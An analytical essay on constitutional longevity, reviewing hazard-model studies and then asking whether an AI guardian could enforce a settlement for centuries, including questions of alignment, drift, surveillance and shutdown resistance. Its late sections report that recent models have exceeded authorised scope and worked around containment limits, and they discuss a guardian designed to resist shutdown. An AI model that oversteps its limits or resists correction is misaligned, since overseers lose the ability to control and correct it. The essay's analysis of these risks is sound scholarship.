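The bottom two ratios look far stronger than the rest partly because of how the researchers measured the variables. They rescaled length, ease of amendment, internal conflict and economic development to run from zero to one, so one unit covers the whole distance between the extremes. Ethnic division already runs from zero to one, since it is the probability that two people picked at random belong to different groups. No drafter moves a constitution from one end of such a scale to the other. Moving a tenth of the way towards easier amendment multiplies the risk by 0.05^0.1, or 0.74, and moving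 a tenth of the way towards greater length multiplies it by 0.87.

If the length scale runs from Bhutan's 165 words to India's 115,325, a constitution as long as Brazil's in 1988 (41,404 words) has about a 31% lower risk of ending in any given year than one as long as the US Constitution (10,165 words).

A coup roughly doubles the risk that a constitution will end, but most constitutions survive one. At the average yearly risk of 4.6%, a constitution has a 13% chance of ending within three years, and a coup raises this to 27%. If the coup also takes the country ten points down the Polity scale, the yearly risk rises to about 5.2 times the average (2.21 × 1.09^10), and the chance of ending within three years rises to about 56%.

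Coups also seem to be partly a symptom of constitutions that were already at risk. The ratio for a coup is 3.37 in a model with shocks alone, but it falls to 2.21 once the model includes features of the constitution and the country.

The largest ratio in the full model, 45.17, is for internal conflict and compares the calmest country-years with the most turbulent. Its 95% range runs from about 6 to 355, so unrest is dangerous to constitutions, but the size of the danger is very uncertain. The conflict index is also crude, giving an anti-government demonstration a weight of 200 and a revolution only 148.

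Ordinary changes of leader had a ratio of 0.83, although the researchers had predicted a ratio above one. An orderly handover may be a sign that the constitution is working. A higher number of new constitutions worldwide also had a slightly protective effect, again contrary to prediction. Gains and losses of territory, shifts towards democracy and a common-law tradition had no clear effect once the model included the other factors. Many scholars had expected a common-law tradition to make constitutions more adaptable.

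When the researchers ran the model separately for democracies and autocracies, internal crises led to new constitutions only in democracies, but the structural features had similar effects in both. The theory is meant to apply to any executive who faces limits, so it depends on this second result.

### Why public ratification helps only in democracies

The researchers recorded whether each constitution required approval by a referendum or a publicly elected convention. In the full model, such approval has a hazard ratio of 1.41, which by itself would mean a shorter life. But the model also lets the effect vary with democracy, and each point on the Polity scale multiplies the ratio by 0.91. At a score of *d*, the total effect is

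1.41 × 0.91^*d*.

This falls below one when *d* reaches about 4. At a score of 10 it is 0.55, so public ratification there cuts the yearly risk by almost half.

The researchers think this is because a referendum under a dictatorship doesn't confer real legitimacy. If people could not safely vote no, nobody can tell from a large majority how many of their fellow citizens would defend the constitution, so the vote gives a ruler little reason to expect resistance. In a democracy the result is better evidence of public support, and everyone can see it.

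It is less clear how democratic a country must be before ratification helps. The draft describes a democracy scale from 0 to 20, on which a score of 4 is still firmly authoritarian, but it plots the scores from −10 to 10. Only the second scale fits the researchers' summary that ratification helps in democracies and not in autocracies. The variation with democracy is one of the weaker findings in the table, significant only at the 10% level. A designer can reasonably conclude that a free vote may help and a staged one won't, but the findings don't support a precise estimate of the benefit.

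### What changed in the 2009 book

Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2009), in *What Makes Constitutions Endure?*, a chapter of the book, describe their theory as one of renegotiation. The executive is no longer at its centre. A constitution is now a bargain among politicians, interest groups and other parties, who stay with it as long as they feel secure under it and otherwise look for a chance to renegotiate. The theory names three design factors that should help a constitution last:

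- inclusion, meaning that many groups take part in making the constitution and in politics under it;
- flexibility, meaning that the constitution can adapt through amendment or interpretation;
- specificity, meaning that it covers many subjects and treats them in detail.

The researchers' view changed most on specificity. In the 2007 draft, they expected long constitutions to die sooner, because detailed commitments would be harder to adapt and more likely to get in an executive's way, but they found that longer constitutions lasted longer. Another version of the draft, with an undated abstract, already lists specificity among the features that help constitutions last, as Elkins and colleagues do in the book.

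Verdugo (2012), a Chilean constitutional lawyer, sets out the reasoning in a Spanish-language review, *La Resistencia de las Constituciones Nacionales*. Detail is supposed to be a sign that the parties negotiated seriously and settled matters that might otherwise divide them later. A vague text leaves those matters to future interpreters, and the parties may fight over the answers. According to the book, detail helps only if it reflects real negotiation. The book also warns against using a constitution to fix rigid public policies.

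In the book's estimates, which Verdugo reports, life expectancy is 14 years for the least inclusive constitutions and 69 years for the most inclusive. It is in the teens for the least detailed constitutions and about 80 years for the most detailed. Constitutions that cover the most subjects last at least twice as long as those that cover the fewest, although the authors put less weight on this result.

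These figures compare extremes, as the rescaled ratios of 2007 do. *An Epidemiological Analysis of Constitutional Mortality* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) suggests a more modest effect, comparing good design to motorcycle helmets, which reduce deaths by 39%, and calling the effect of design almost as dramatic. If a designer could lower the yearly risk by 39% at every age, a median lifespan of 19 years would become about 31.

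Constitutional review was one of the strongest design features in the 2007 draft, with a ratio of 0.57, but according to Verdugo the book finds its effect on longevity unclear. The authors still argue that it matters, mainly from case studies, which Verdugo considers weaker than the statistical chapters. The book covers 935 constitutional systems, compared with 792 in the draft. A finding that weakens when researchers add cases or revise their measures is a poor basis for an institution meant to last centuries. Flexibility remained central in both versions.

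### How far to trust the results

The researchers lacked the texts of 140 of the 792 constitutions in the draft, or 18%. They replaced any missing value with that variable's average for the year. This keeps every constitution in the analysis, but it treats guesses as observations and makes the results look more precise than they are. The researchers advise caution about marginally significant results, including the variation in the effect of public ratification.

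The amendment result is also less precise than reported. Ease of amendment is an estimate from another model, and Elkins and colleagues acknowledge that the standard errors should reflect this. They describe no adjustment for countries that appear many times. Haiti and the Dominican Republic together contribute 53 constitutions, and constitutions from the same country are not independent tests.

Inclusion is hard to measure because nobody had records of who sat in every drafting assembly since 1789, so the researchers used substitutes in the 2007 draft. One was whether a foreign power occupied the country at the time, which had no clear effect. Another was whether the country was becoming more democratic around the year of adoption. Each Polity point gained went with a yearly risk 0.96 times as high, so a rise of ten points goes with about a third less risk. But a country that is moving quickly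 towards democracy differs from others in many ways besides who was included in the drafting. The measure of specificity has a similar weakness. As Verdugo points out, a long text doesn't prove that anyone negotiated over it. The researchers look closely at the negotiations in only a few countries and assume that the rest follow the same pattern.

The researchers also proposed the theory of specificity, that detail prolongs a constitution's life, after seeing the result. They then used the same constitutions as evidence for it. A fair test would need constitutions they had not already examined.

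Evidence from American states points the other way. A 2005 study by the economists Daniel Berkowitz and Karen Clay, which Elkins and colleagues cite, found that shorter state constitutions were more durable. Both results can be correct. A state constitution may gain little from detail because the federal constitution above it already settles many of the most dangerous disputes, while a national constitution has no such document above it. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to add thousands of words to a settlement in the hope of making it last longer.

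Length may also be a result of survival, because constitutions that last for decades tend to gather amendments that make them longer. The count of 115,325 words for India's constitution includes changes up to 2002. If the measure of length includes such additions, the hazard ratio exaggerates the benefit of writing a long constitution. Wealth may likewise be both a cause and a result of survival. Countries whose constitutions had lasted more than 17 years received an average of $1.54 billion a year in foreign direct investment between 1970 and 2000, compared with $0.38 billion for the others. Investors may prefer stable rules, and the resulting growth may then help to keep the rules stable. The researchers draw no causal conclusion from these figures.

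A more serious difficulty is that stable countries may choose different designs from unstable ones. Suppose half of all countries are stable, with a yearly risk of 2%, and half are unstable, with a risk of 6%. Suppose also that constitutional review has no effect on these risks, and that 80% of the stable countries adopt it but only 20% of the unstable ones do. Constitutions with review then have an average risk of 2.8%, and those without it 5.2%. The hazard ratio is 0.54, close to the 0.57 in the 2007 model, even though review has no effect in this example.

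The model reduces this problem by controlling for wealth, democracy, ethnic division and the age of the state. It can't remove the influence of anything it leaves out, such as trust between rival parties, which would make people more willing both to accept a court's rulings and to keep the constitution.

In *An Examination of the Long-Term Determinants of Constitutional Endurance*, Kyriacou and López Velásquez (2015) added some of the missing factors to the original model, including geography, linguistic and genetic diversity, and historical legacies. Using data from 1879 to 2005, they found that natural endowments, diversity and history affected the risk of failure even after accounting for design and current conditions. Design can still matter, but if these factors also influence which designs countries choose, estimates of its effect will include some of the effect of geography and history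 unless the model accounts for them.

*The Preamble in Constitutional Endurance*, a study of whether preamble content affects survival, used a Cox model and found that the period in which a constitution was adopted had a large effect on its survival. This agrees with the ratio of 1.72 for constitutions written after 1945. Designers can't control this factor, and neither result explains why later constitutions are more fragile.

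The United States Constitution is an exception to the book's theory. Elkins and colleagues describe it as low on flexibility, inclusion and specificity, yet it has outlived every other written national constitution. They compare it to Jeanne Calment, the Frenchwoman who lived to 122 despite smoking well past 100. One exception doesn't refute a statistical pattern, but it shows that the three design factors can leave much of an individual constitution's fate unexplained.

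### How much of survival a drafter controls

Drafters can decide whom to include, how detailed to make the text, how people may amend it and whether a court may review laws, but not their country's history, its neighbours' constitutions or the century they write in. Elkins and colleagues add that survival also depends on decisions people later make under the constitution, and that drafters can influence those decisions only indirectly.

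Both shocks and lasting features help to explain which constitutions survive. Log-likelihood measures how well a model fits the data. In the 2007 draft, adding lasting features to a model with only shocks improves twice the log-likelihood by 209, and adding shocks to a model with only lasting features improves it by 149. Both improvements are far too large to be chance. But the lasting features include wealth, ethnic division and the period of adoption as well as design, so not all of the 209 can be attributed to the drafters.

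If every design effect were causal, drafters could cut a constitution's hazard to roughly 0.29 times its original level by adding constitutional review (a hazard ratio of 0.57), expanding the text from the length of the American constitution to that of the Brazilian one (0.69) and making amendment easier by a tenth of the scale (0.74). For a constitution with the median life of 19 years and a constant hazard, these changes would raise the median life to about 65 years and the chance of reaching 100 years from 2.6% to about 34%.

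That would be a large improvement, but it is probably too optimistic. If constitutional review has no effect, which the book's unclear result leaves possible, the median is about 37 years and the chance of reaching 100 is about 15%. The gain is smaller still if the other two designs are associated with longer life because stable countries prefer them. A careful drafter might therefore hope to add a few decades to a constitution's life, with more confidence in flexibility and inclusion than in the length of the text.

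The same arithmetic gives a constitution with all three changes at full strength about a one in 44,000 chance of lasting 1,000 years. A 90% chance would require a hazard 350 times lower. Moving from the worst to the best recorded value on review, length and ease of amendment together would make it only about 135 times lower, and an average constitution has less room for improvement because it doesn't start from the worst values. For a settlement meant to last 1,000 years, most of the reduction in risk would have to come from something other than the features in the 2007 model that a drafter can choose.

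## Which causes of death an AI guardian could remove

If better drafting isn't enough, the case for permanent enforcement depends on the enforcer. At present, the people who enforce a constitution also live under it, and they often fail to act together. An AI guardian would not have that problem, but the constitution would still face other causes of death, and the guardian could make some of them worse.

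### Contracts, constitutions and the missing guarantor

When a firm breaks a contract, its partner can go to an independent court. Russell Hardin and Peter Ordeshook argued that a constitution is not a contract in this sense. Elkins and colleagues agree, because a contract needs a guarantor independent of the parties, and a constitution has none.

An outside guarantor enforces a settlement without being a party to it or depending on the parties for its power. A constitutional court does not qualify, because it relies on police and soldiers whom the president commands. Foreign powers have promised to act as guarantors in a few countries, such as Cyprus and Bosnia, but most constitutions have had no outside guarantor.

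Citizens and officials therefore have to stop a breach themselves, and each has a reason to wait for the others. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats this as a coordination problem, in which each citizen's best choice depends on what the others do. Weingast (2005), in *The Constitutional Dilemma of Economic Liberty*, begins with the simplest case, which has two citizens and a sovereign who controls the government.

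Suppose each citizen loses 3 if a breach succeeds and loses 1 by resisting. Resistance succeeds only if both citizens take part. The numbers are invented, but they keep the outcomes in the order Elkins and colleagues describe.

| Payoff to one citizen | The other resists | The other acquiesces |
|---|---|---|
| Resist | −1 | −4 |
| Acquiesce | −3 | −3 |

A citizen who is sure whether the other will resist or stay at home does better by doing the same. If the other resists with probability *p*, resisting yields −*p* − 4(1 − *p*) on average, which is better than the −3 from staying at home only when *p* is above one-third.

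Resistance is harder when it needs more people. If it fails unless ten people all join, each must believe there is more than a one-in-three chance that the other nine will all join. If those nine decide independently, each has to be at least 89% likely to join.

A written rule can raise these probabilities. When the text requires an election in November and the president cancels it, everyone sees the same breach and knows that others have seen it. Elkins and colleagues describe the constitution as a focal point for this reason. They also compare the citizens' problem to a prisoner's dilemma, but the comparison doesn't quite fit. In the table, a shared expectation of resistance is enough to make resisting the better choice, while in a prisoner's dilemma a citizen would do better by acquiescing even if certain that the others would resist.

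A ruler can also divide the citizens. Suppose she takes 3 from the first and gives 1 of it to the second. The second gains 1 if he acquiesces and loses 1 if he joins a successful protest, so he has no immediate reason to help. He might still help if he expected to be the next victim. Weingast thinks citizens have difficulty resolving such asymmetries without someone to coordinate them.

Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) apply the same reasoning to everyone who could disrupt a democracy, including an incumbent who has lost an election and a group that might seize power by force. Democracy survives only if each has an incentive to follow the rules. They estimate the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years, which suggests this condition is hard to maintain.

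If an AI guardian could defeat a breach by itself, neither citizen would need to guess whether the other would resist. Both could stay at home and lose nothing, because the executive would fail anyway. If the executive knew this, she would probably not try. The lifespan data come almost entirely from constitutions without such an enforcer, so the nineteen-year median is not direct evidence of how long a constitution with one would last.

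This holds only if the guardian is outside the parties' control. If the president could cut off its electricity or its supply of new chips, it would be no more independent than a court. Even an independent guardian might, if it later failed, leave the constitution weaker than if it had never had one. Elkins and colleagues suggest that citizens learn over time what a constitution requires and get used to cooperating in its defence. Citizens who had relied on a guardian for a century would have had no such practice.

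### The argument in *AGI and Lock-in*

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give a four-part argument that an institution run by AI could avoid the usual causes of collapse. They are more confident in some parts than in others.

They begin with storage. Writing preserves words but loses most of what the writers thought, so nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a moral problem created by new technology. An AI system could discuss hard cases at length with a constitution's founders, and later generations could consult a stored copy of the system. Error correction across several copies would keep it exact. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given point in the data, the chance that a majority are wrong there is about 0.03%. With five copies, it is about 0.001%. Keeping the copies far apart would help make their errors independent, as these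 figures assume.

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that error correction can keep the stored interpretation the same. But if the founders misunderstood each other, or the system misunderstood them, error correction would preserve that mistake too.

Second, aligned AI systems could do all the work on which the institution's survival depends, including producing its energy and materials, so nobody could bring it down by going on strike. Finnveden and colleagues point out that the institution's builders would face an easier alignment problem than AI developers usually do. They could use systems of roughly human ability instead of far more capable ones, and they could accept slow and expensive methods because a dominant institution could forbid unaligned competitors. A system that enforced a weapons ban, for example, also wouldn't have to settle every borderline case exactly as its makers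 would, as long as it stopped the serious violations.

The third part deals with drift. A system's goals could shift as it learns if they are not separate from the rest of its knowledge, and the concepts its makers used to state a goal can also change. Suppose a constitution gives every citizen a vote, and 300 years later people disagree about whether a digital mind can be a citizen. Reloading the original system would not settle this alone, because someone would have to explain the new world to it, and the explanation could influence its answer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing many copies in different ways and letting them compare their conclusions. Less experienced copies could also supervise more experienced ones.

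If the copies still disagreed, a cautious institution could choose a safe but less than ideal option and keep its systems from considering the question further. In the extreme, it could halt philosophical and technological progress so that no new questions arose. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They are somewhat less certain about alignment and drift than about storage, and admit that they can't identify and exclude every source of drift.

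The last part concerns rivals. An institution with uncontested military and economic power could run enough loyal AI systems to far outnumber both people and disloyal systems, and could watch anyone who might threaten it. Finnveden and colleagues estimated in 2023 that computing power similar to or greater than a human brain's would rent for about $10 an hour. At that price, watching one person around the clock would cost nearly $88,000 a year. They expect the price to fall a long way, and they doubt that a dominant institution would need so much surveillance. It might only have to control the most destructive weapons and prevent unauthorised departures into space. They call this part solid too, but they are unsure how much control is needed, mainly because of cybersecurity. A world with centralised power might be more exposed to a single hack.

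They are especially confident that a civilisation on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could stagnate completely. They also think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, leaving aside the chance of meeting aliens. The argument about Earth is of limited use to most constitution-makers, who want their country to keep changing while its basic rules stay in force.

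### The effect on each cause of death

Finnveden and colleagues list several reasons why past governments fell and argue that each could matter less in future. They say the list is not exhaustive. The table applies their reasoning to the main causes of constitutional death.

| Cause | Likely effect of an AI guardian | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Coup | Removes most of the risk | Nobody can secretly change the loyalties of military and police systems |
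| Executive breach | Removes open breaches | The executive can't switch off the guardian or control its interpretation |
| War | Removes the risk for a global hegemon; otherwise leaves or worsens it | No rival is strong enough to win |
| Secession or merger | Delays it, and may make it more violent | The guardian can hold the territory together |
| Diffusion | Delays its effect | The guardian's loyalty doesn't depend on public opinion |
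| Loss of fit with society | Worsens it, unless the rules allow enough change | Society keeps changing |

If AI systems loyal to the constitution did the work of soldiers, a general who attempted a coup would have nobody to lead. Rebels without inside help would then have to defeat the state's forces, which would be nearly impossible if the guardian were strong enough.

The danger would move to the people who build and update those systems. An engineer who could alter their goals unnoticed would be in a better position than any general, because he would not have to persuade any officers. Automation would also remove the safeguard that human staff provide. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, argue that civil servants and police have a reason to refuse unlawful orders if they expect a later, law-abiding government not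 to enforce those orders. That prospect might not deter a machine whose goals had been altered.

The guardian would raise the executive's expected punishment until she could never expect to gain by discarding the constitution. She could still amend it lawfully, as she does in the earlier example, where she gains 10 from the change and loses 4 by making it lawfully. She might also try to influence how the guardian interpreted its task. In an emergency like the one Indira Gandhi declared in India, the guardian would have to decide whether the danger was real, and a ruler who controlled its information could mislead it.

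The scale of the guardian's power matters most clearly for war. Finnveden and colleagues give the example of Germany's supposed thousand-year Reich, which ended after 12 years because other states defeated it. A global hegemon would have no foreign enemies, but a single country with a guardian would, and a defeat could still end its constitution. Elkins and colleagues identified 89 episodes of foreign occupation, 42 of which came with a new constitution.

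A guardian might also make defeat worse. A government losing a war can sometimes offer to change its constitution as part of a peace settlement. A guardian with orders to preserve the text would refuse the change, and the enemy would have to destroy the guardian or give up. AI-enforced treaties could prevent some of these wars if both sides could verify them.

Secession creates a similar conflict within the country. A guardian with enough force could keep a region from leaving, but the region's people might then want to leave even more. Some break-ups are also agreed by both sides. The Czech and Slovak governments agreed to divide Czechoslovakia, and a guardian of the old federal constitution might have blocked them. Mergers, such as that of North and South Yemen, raise the same problem. A lawful procedure for leaving or joining would reduce the pressure to break the constitution more safely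 than force.

Diffusion works through people's wishes, which an AI guardian would not directly change. Finnveden and colleagues cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. This was dangerous because the state relied on those members, and it would matter much less if AI systems did their work. Citizens could still see a better constitution in another country and ask for it, but under a single world government they would have no foreign constitutions to copy.

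An AI guardian would do least to prevent loss of fit, and the technology that made it possible might speed up that loss. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could accelerate technological and social change so much that people would see a lot of turmoil in a single year. If constitutions go out of date with the amount of change rather than with time, and ten years of change happened in each year, a constitution would age nineteen years in about two. Elkins and colleagues expect a rigid constitution to do well when change is slow and badly when it is fast. In the past, people have escaped such constitutions by breaking them. A guardian would prevent this, so the constitution would survive while serving the country less and less well.

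MacAskill's Forethought essay describes conditions that could eventually end the pressure to change a constitution. A society that had already invented nearly everything would face few upheavals from new technology, and a ruler who could design later generations might make them approve of the constitution. Neither would help during the decades of rapid change that he expects first. The second would also secure people's consent by deciding in advance what they want.

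### How much of the risk would have to go

If a guardian removes a share *r* of the historical hazard of 3.65% a year, the remaining hazard is 0.0365 × (1 − *r*). A constitution's median lifespan is then 19 / (1 − *r*) years, and its chance of lasting 1,000 years is e^(−36.5 × (1 − *r*)). These formulas assume that the hazard stays constant.

| Share of risk removed | Median lifespan (years) | Chance of 100 years | Chance of 1,000 years |
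|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38 | 16% | about 1 in 80 million |
| 70% | 63 | 33% | about 1 in 57,000 |
| 90% | 190 | 69% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 1,900 | 96% | 69% |
| 99.9% | 19,000 | 99.6% | 96% |

Nobody has measured the share of past constitutional deaths due to each cause, so a designer can't yet say which row a guardian would reach. If coups and executive breaches account for 70% of the risk and a guardian removes them completely, the median lifespan would still be only 63 years. To do better, the guardian would have to deal with war and the other causes in the table, where its effect is more doubtful.

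A guardian's chance of lasting also depends on how many upheavals it faces. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* quotes an estimate that the median country faces violent political change about once every eight years. At that rate, a guardian would face 125 such events in 1,000 years. If it had an independent 99% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving them all would be 28%. With a 99.9% chance each time, its overall chance would be 88%.

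A guardian would also add a cause of death, its own failure. Suppose it removes 99% of the historical risk but has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of failing in a way that ends the settlement. That second risk lowers the chance of lasting 1,000 years from 69% to about 26%, and the median lifespan from 1,900 years to about 500.

These figures apply only if the guardian works. If a designer thinks there is a 60% chance that lasting alignment is possible, and an unaligned guardian would leave the settlement with at least the ordinary risk of ending, the chance of reaching 1,000 years can't be much above 60%, however well an aligned guardian would perform. Finnveden and colleagues' "more likely than not" judgement of feasibility therefore falls well short of the confidence that a 1,000-year mandate would need.

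### Blocked change can return in another form

The calculations also assume that removing one cause leaves the others as likely as before, but several causes can follow from the same grievance. A group that can't amend a constitution may support a coup, and if the guardian prevents coups, the group may turn to armed revolt or seek help from a foreign government. According to Law & Liberty, one of Weingast's conditions for stability is that a regime should not threaten citizens' assets and well-being, because threatened citizens often support action outside the constitution.

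Even a small return of blocked risk matters over centuries. If a guardian blocks 99% of the historical risk, but a tenth of that returns in a form it can't stop, it has removed only 89%. The median lifespan of a constitution then falls from 1,900 years to about 174, and the chance of lasting 1,000 years falls from 69% to 1.9%.

In the United States before the Civil War, a credible guarantee kept the peace for decades. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, argue that American constitutional democracy was self-enforcing by about 1800, except on slavery. Weingast argues in *American Civil War Project* that this exception was manageable as long as the country kept a balance between slave and free states, which gave the South a veto over national policy. Attacks on slavery could not succeed, so most Northerners didn't think them worth pursuing.

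New territory threatened the balance three times. Compromises preserved it in 1820 and 1850, but an attempt at another failed in 1861, and war followed. A guardian that had enforced the balance might have prevented the war, which supports the idea that reliable enforcement discourages conflict, but it would have done so by protecting slavery. Opposition to slavery persisted while the veto held, and it became far more dangerous to the settlement once the veto was in doubt.

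Reliable enforcement could reduce pressure in other cases. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that groups who don't trust each other to keep a compromise could jointly design AI systems to enforce it. Each side would then have less reason to strike first. Weingast, as quoted by Econlib, argued that successful constitutions lower the stakes of politics and protect what citizens value most. A guardian could help lower the stakes if it ensured that the losers of an election would be safe and could compete again. But if it made the founding settlement permanent, the stakes at the founding would be much higher, and a group that expected to lose would have strong reason to fight before the guardian began enforcing it.

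A fully dominant AI guardian might defeat every revolt and so preserve the constitution however often opposition returned. If the guardian also prevented people from changing the system by voting, the constitution would last because nobody could overthrow it, and observers couldn't infer from its survival whether people still accepted it.

### Whether AI systems keep to their mandate

An AI guardian could exceed its authority and so threaten the constitution. Developers' own disclosures from 2026 show that leading models do not reliably stay within the scope people have authorised. Some have gone beyond their assigned tasks or worked around technical limits meant to contain them.

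This is a strong reason not to give any current system the powers of a guardian. A coding agent that oversteps its task can do serious damage, but engineers can usually shut it down. The guardian would control the police and the army, and its makers would have designed it to resist shutdown by anyone who wanted to escape the constitution. It might not be able to tell an illegitimate shutdown from a legitimate attempt to correct it.

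The evidence is weaker against the claim that a reliable guardian will eventually be possible, because developers build today's models to be useful and competitive and release new ones often. Finnveden and colleagues imagine an institution that could take as long as it needed and use inefficient systems because they were easier to understand. Such an institution might solve problems that commercial developers have not. But the 2026 record shows that a system can be very capable without being reliable about its limits. A country eager to install a guardian could therefore have one that is strong enough to rule but not yet trustworthy.

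Testing could not close this gap by itself. A 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years requires a total hazard of about one in 9,500 a year. To be 95% confident from testing alone that a guardian's failure rate was below that level, its makers would need about 28,500 years of operation without a serious failure. They could run 28,500 copies for a year instead, but the copies would all have the same weights and might share the same flaw. A one-year test would also not expose them to the conditions a guardian would face after 700 years.

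Voting among copies also protects less when the copies share flaws. If five copies each have an independent 1% error rate, the majority will be wrong about once in 100,000 decisions, but if they all make the same mistake in the same situation, it will be wrong once in 100. Finnveden and colleagues note a related problem: a system could behave well in every test and badly only in situations that its testers can't create. They propose closer supervision in such situations, along with tools for inspecting the system's internal reasoning. They think it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for it could eventually build highly transparent AGI.

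### Is history a fair guide?

The best argument against relying on the historical record is that past constitutions were enforced by humans, who could change sides and who eventually died and left the work to successors with different views. If AI systems remove those weaknesses, the past failure rate is little guide to how long a constitution enforced by AI would last. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. Political change could likewise continue for centuries and then stop.

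The risk also doesn't have to stay constant. MacAskill describes a government that secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. If each period lasts twice as long as the one before and has a 95% chance of success, the government has a 70% chance of getting through seven periods, which cover 1,270 years. If the yearly risk had stayed at its level in the first decade, the chance of lasting even 1,000 years would have been 0.6%. So a guardian that improved steadily could do well over the long term without being close to perfect at the start.

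But a settlement has to survive until its guardian is ready. If building and installing one took ten years, a settlement as likely to end each year as past constitutions were would have a 31% chance of ending first. Politicians, whose rivalries have ended many constitutions, would also have to agree on what the guardian should enforce and who should build it.

The evidence on particular causes is mixed too. Caplan considered leadership succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, which suggests that rulers who never aged would greatly reduce such change. But Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. Most dictators evidently lose power for other reasons, so removing an obvious cause may achieve less than expected.

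The strongest reason to take the record of past constitutions seriously is that the list of causes an AI guardian removes would have to be nearly complete. If a cause missing from the list accounted for even one in 350 past deaths, it would use up all the risk that a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years allows. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim to have a list that complete.

The historical record is therefore a better guide to how often people will want to replace a settlement than to how often they would succeed against an AI guardian. For a single country, a reasonable estimate starts from the rate at which constitutions have ended in the past and lowers it only for causes that there is good evidence the guardian can stop. Coups would be the first candidate. The estimated risk from loss of fit should stay at its historical level or higher until the designer has shown that the rules for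 change can deal with it.

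## Testing the forecast on constitutions guaranteed by outsiders

Foreign armies and diplomats have enforced constitutions, though no AI guardian has. An occupying army is close to an outside guarantor because the country's politicians don't command it. If independent enforcement makes constitutions last, those written under occupation should have tended to last, at least while the occupier stayed.

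### What happened to constitutions written under occupation

The 2007 model by Elkins and colleagues found no clear effect from foreign occupation, but the estimate is imprecise. The hazard ratio was 1.04 with a standard error of 0.27, which gives a 95% range of about 0.6 to 1.7. The direction of the ratio is also unclear, because the researchers describe the variable as foreign occupation but label its row in the results "Indigenous Character". On either reading, the range is consistent with occupation cutting the yearly risk by a third or raising it by half.

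Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton looked more closely the next year in *Baghdad, Tokyo, Kabul*, which identified 107 occupations in 59 countries since 1816. Only 26 of these led to a new constitution during the occupation or soon after it, but some led to several, for a total of 42 constitutions. (The 2007 draft links 42 of 89 occupations to a new constitution, but the 42 may be constitutions, not occupations.) Russia, the United States and France were the main occupiers in 31 of the 42 cases.

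These constitutions had a life expectancy of about thirteen years, compared with seventeen for all constitutions. If the yearly risk were constant, that difference would mean a hazard ratio of about 1.3. This is within the range from the 2007 model, so the two results don't conflict. Some of the difference probably comes from the wars that led to the occupations, since defeat in war is itself a risk factor.

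Life expectancy falls to five years when time under occupation is excluded, according to *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2008). Half of the constitutions that outlasted the occupier were replaced within two years of its departure.

Of the 42 constitutions that Elkins and colleagues list, twenty lasted five years or less and ten lasted more than twenty years. Two of those ten are the best evidence that a strong outsider can keep a constitution in force. Hungary's 1949 constitution lasted forty years, until 1989, the year the researchers say the Soviet occupation ended. Poland's 1952 constitution also lasted forty years, only three of them after the Soviet occupation.

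An occupier's presence is not enough to keep a constitution in force. Afghanistan adopted constitutions in 1979, 1980, 1985 and 1987, all during a single Soviet occupation. An occupier may accept a new constitution or want one itself. The lifespan data therefore don't isolate the effect of an enforcer committed to one particular text, as an AI guardian would be.

### How a guarantor can discourage compromise

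Even a committed guarantor can make a country's politics less stable. After the Spanish-American War, the United States occupied Cuba and had it include the Platt Amendment in its 1902 constitution, under which the United States would intervene if democratic institutions failed. Elkins and colleagues cite the legal scholar Paul Carrington's account, in which Cuban factions then refused to compromise and each tried to get the United States to intervene on its side.

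For example, suppose two factions are disputing something worth 10, and a compromise would give each of them 5. If a faction refuses, it loses 2 from the resulting disorder, and the guarantor then awards all 10 to one side. A faction that expects to win with probability *q* gets 10*q* − 2 on average by refusing, which is more than the 5 from compromising only when *q* is above 0.7.

A guarantor whose decisions are hard to predict can cause the conflict it was meant to prevent. Both factions may believe that they have a 75% chance of winning, even though they can't both be right, and then both will refuse to compromise. If instead they know that the guarantor is equally likely to favour either side, refusing is worth only 3 and both will compromise.

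An AI guardian could do better than the United States did in Cuba if, before a dispute escalated, the parties could ask a copy of it how it would rule. They would then be less likely to have false hopes about the ruling. But if its rulings depended on which side presented more persuasive evidence, the factions would compete to influence it, much as Cuba's factions competed for American support.

### Cyprus

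Three states guaranteed the 1960 constitution of Cyprus, and nobody could lawfully amend its basic articles. A designer might want both protections for an AI-enforced settlement, but the constitution broke down within about three years.

At the historical hazard rate of 3.65% a year, about 10% of constitutions end within three years, so one early failure doesn't show that these protections did harm. The comparison is rough, because a constitution can break down in practice while its text formally survives. But the case shows that a guarantee from several states and a set of unamendable articles are not enough to make a constitution work.

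The two protections can also conflict. If an unamendable article proves unworkable, the parties can't lawfully change it, so they have to live with it or break it. If they break it, the guarantors have to either use force to uphold an article that may have few supporters left or let the breach stand. An AI guardian with orders to enforce every article would have to use force.

Elkins and colleagues don't include Cyprus among their occupations because they exclude cases where a foreign power holds only part of a country, and Turkey controls only the north of the island. They also exclude occupations by multinational forces, and Bosnia isn't in their data either. Their statistics therefore provide little evidence about guarantees shared by several foreign powers.

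### Bosnia and its High Representative

Bosnia and Herzegovina's constitution dates from 1995, when the Dayton peace agreement ended the country's war. An international official called the High Representative can impose laws and remove officials. The Steering Board of the Peace Implementation Council, whose members include the United States and several European countries, appoints the High Representative.

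The arrangement has worked by the formal test of constitutional death, because the constitution was still in force in December 2026, after 31 years. About 32% of constitutions would last that long at the historical hazard rate, so the result is good but not exceptional.

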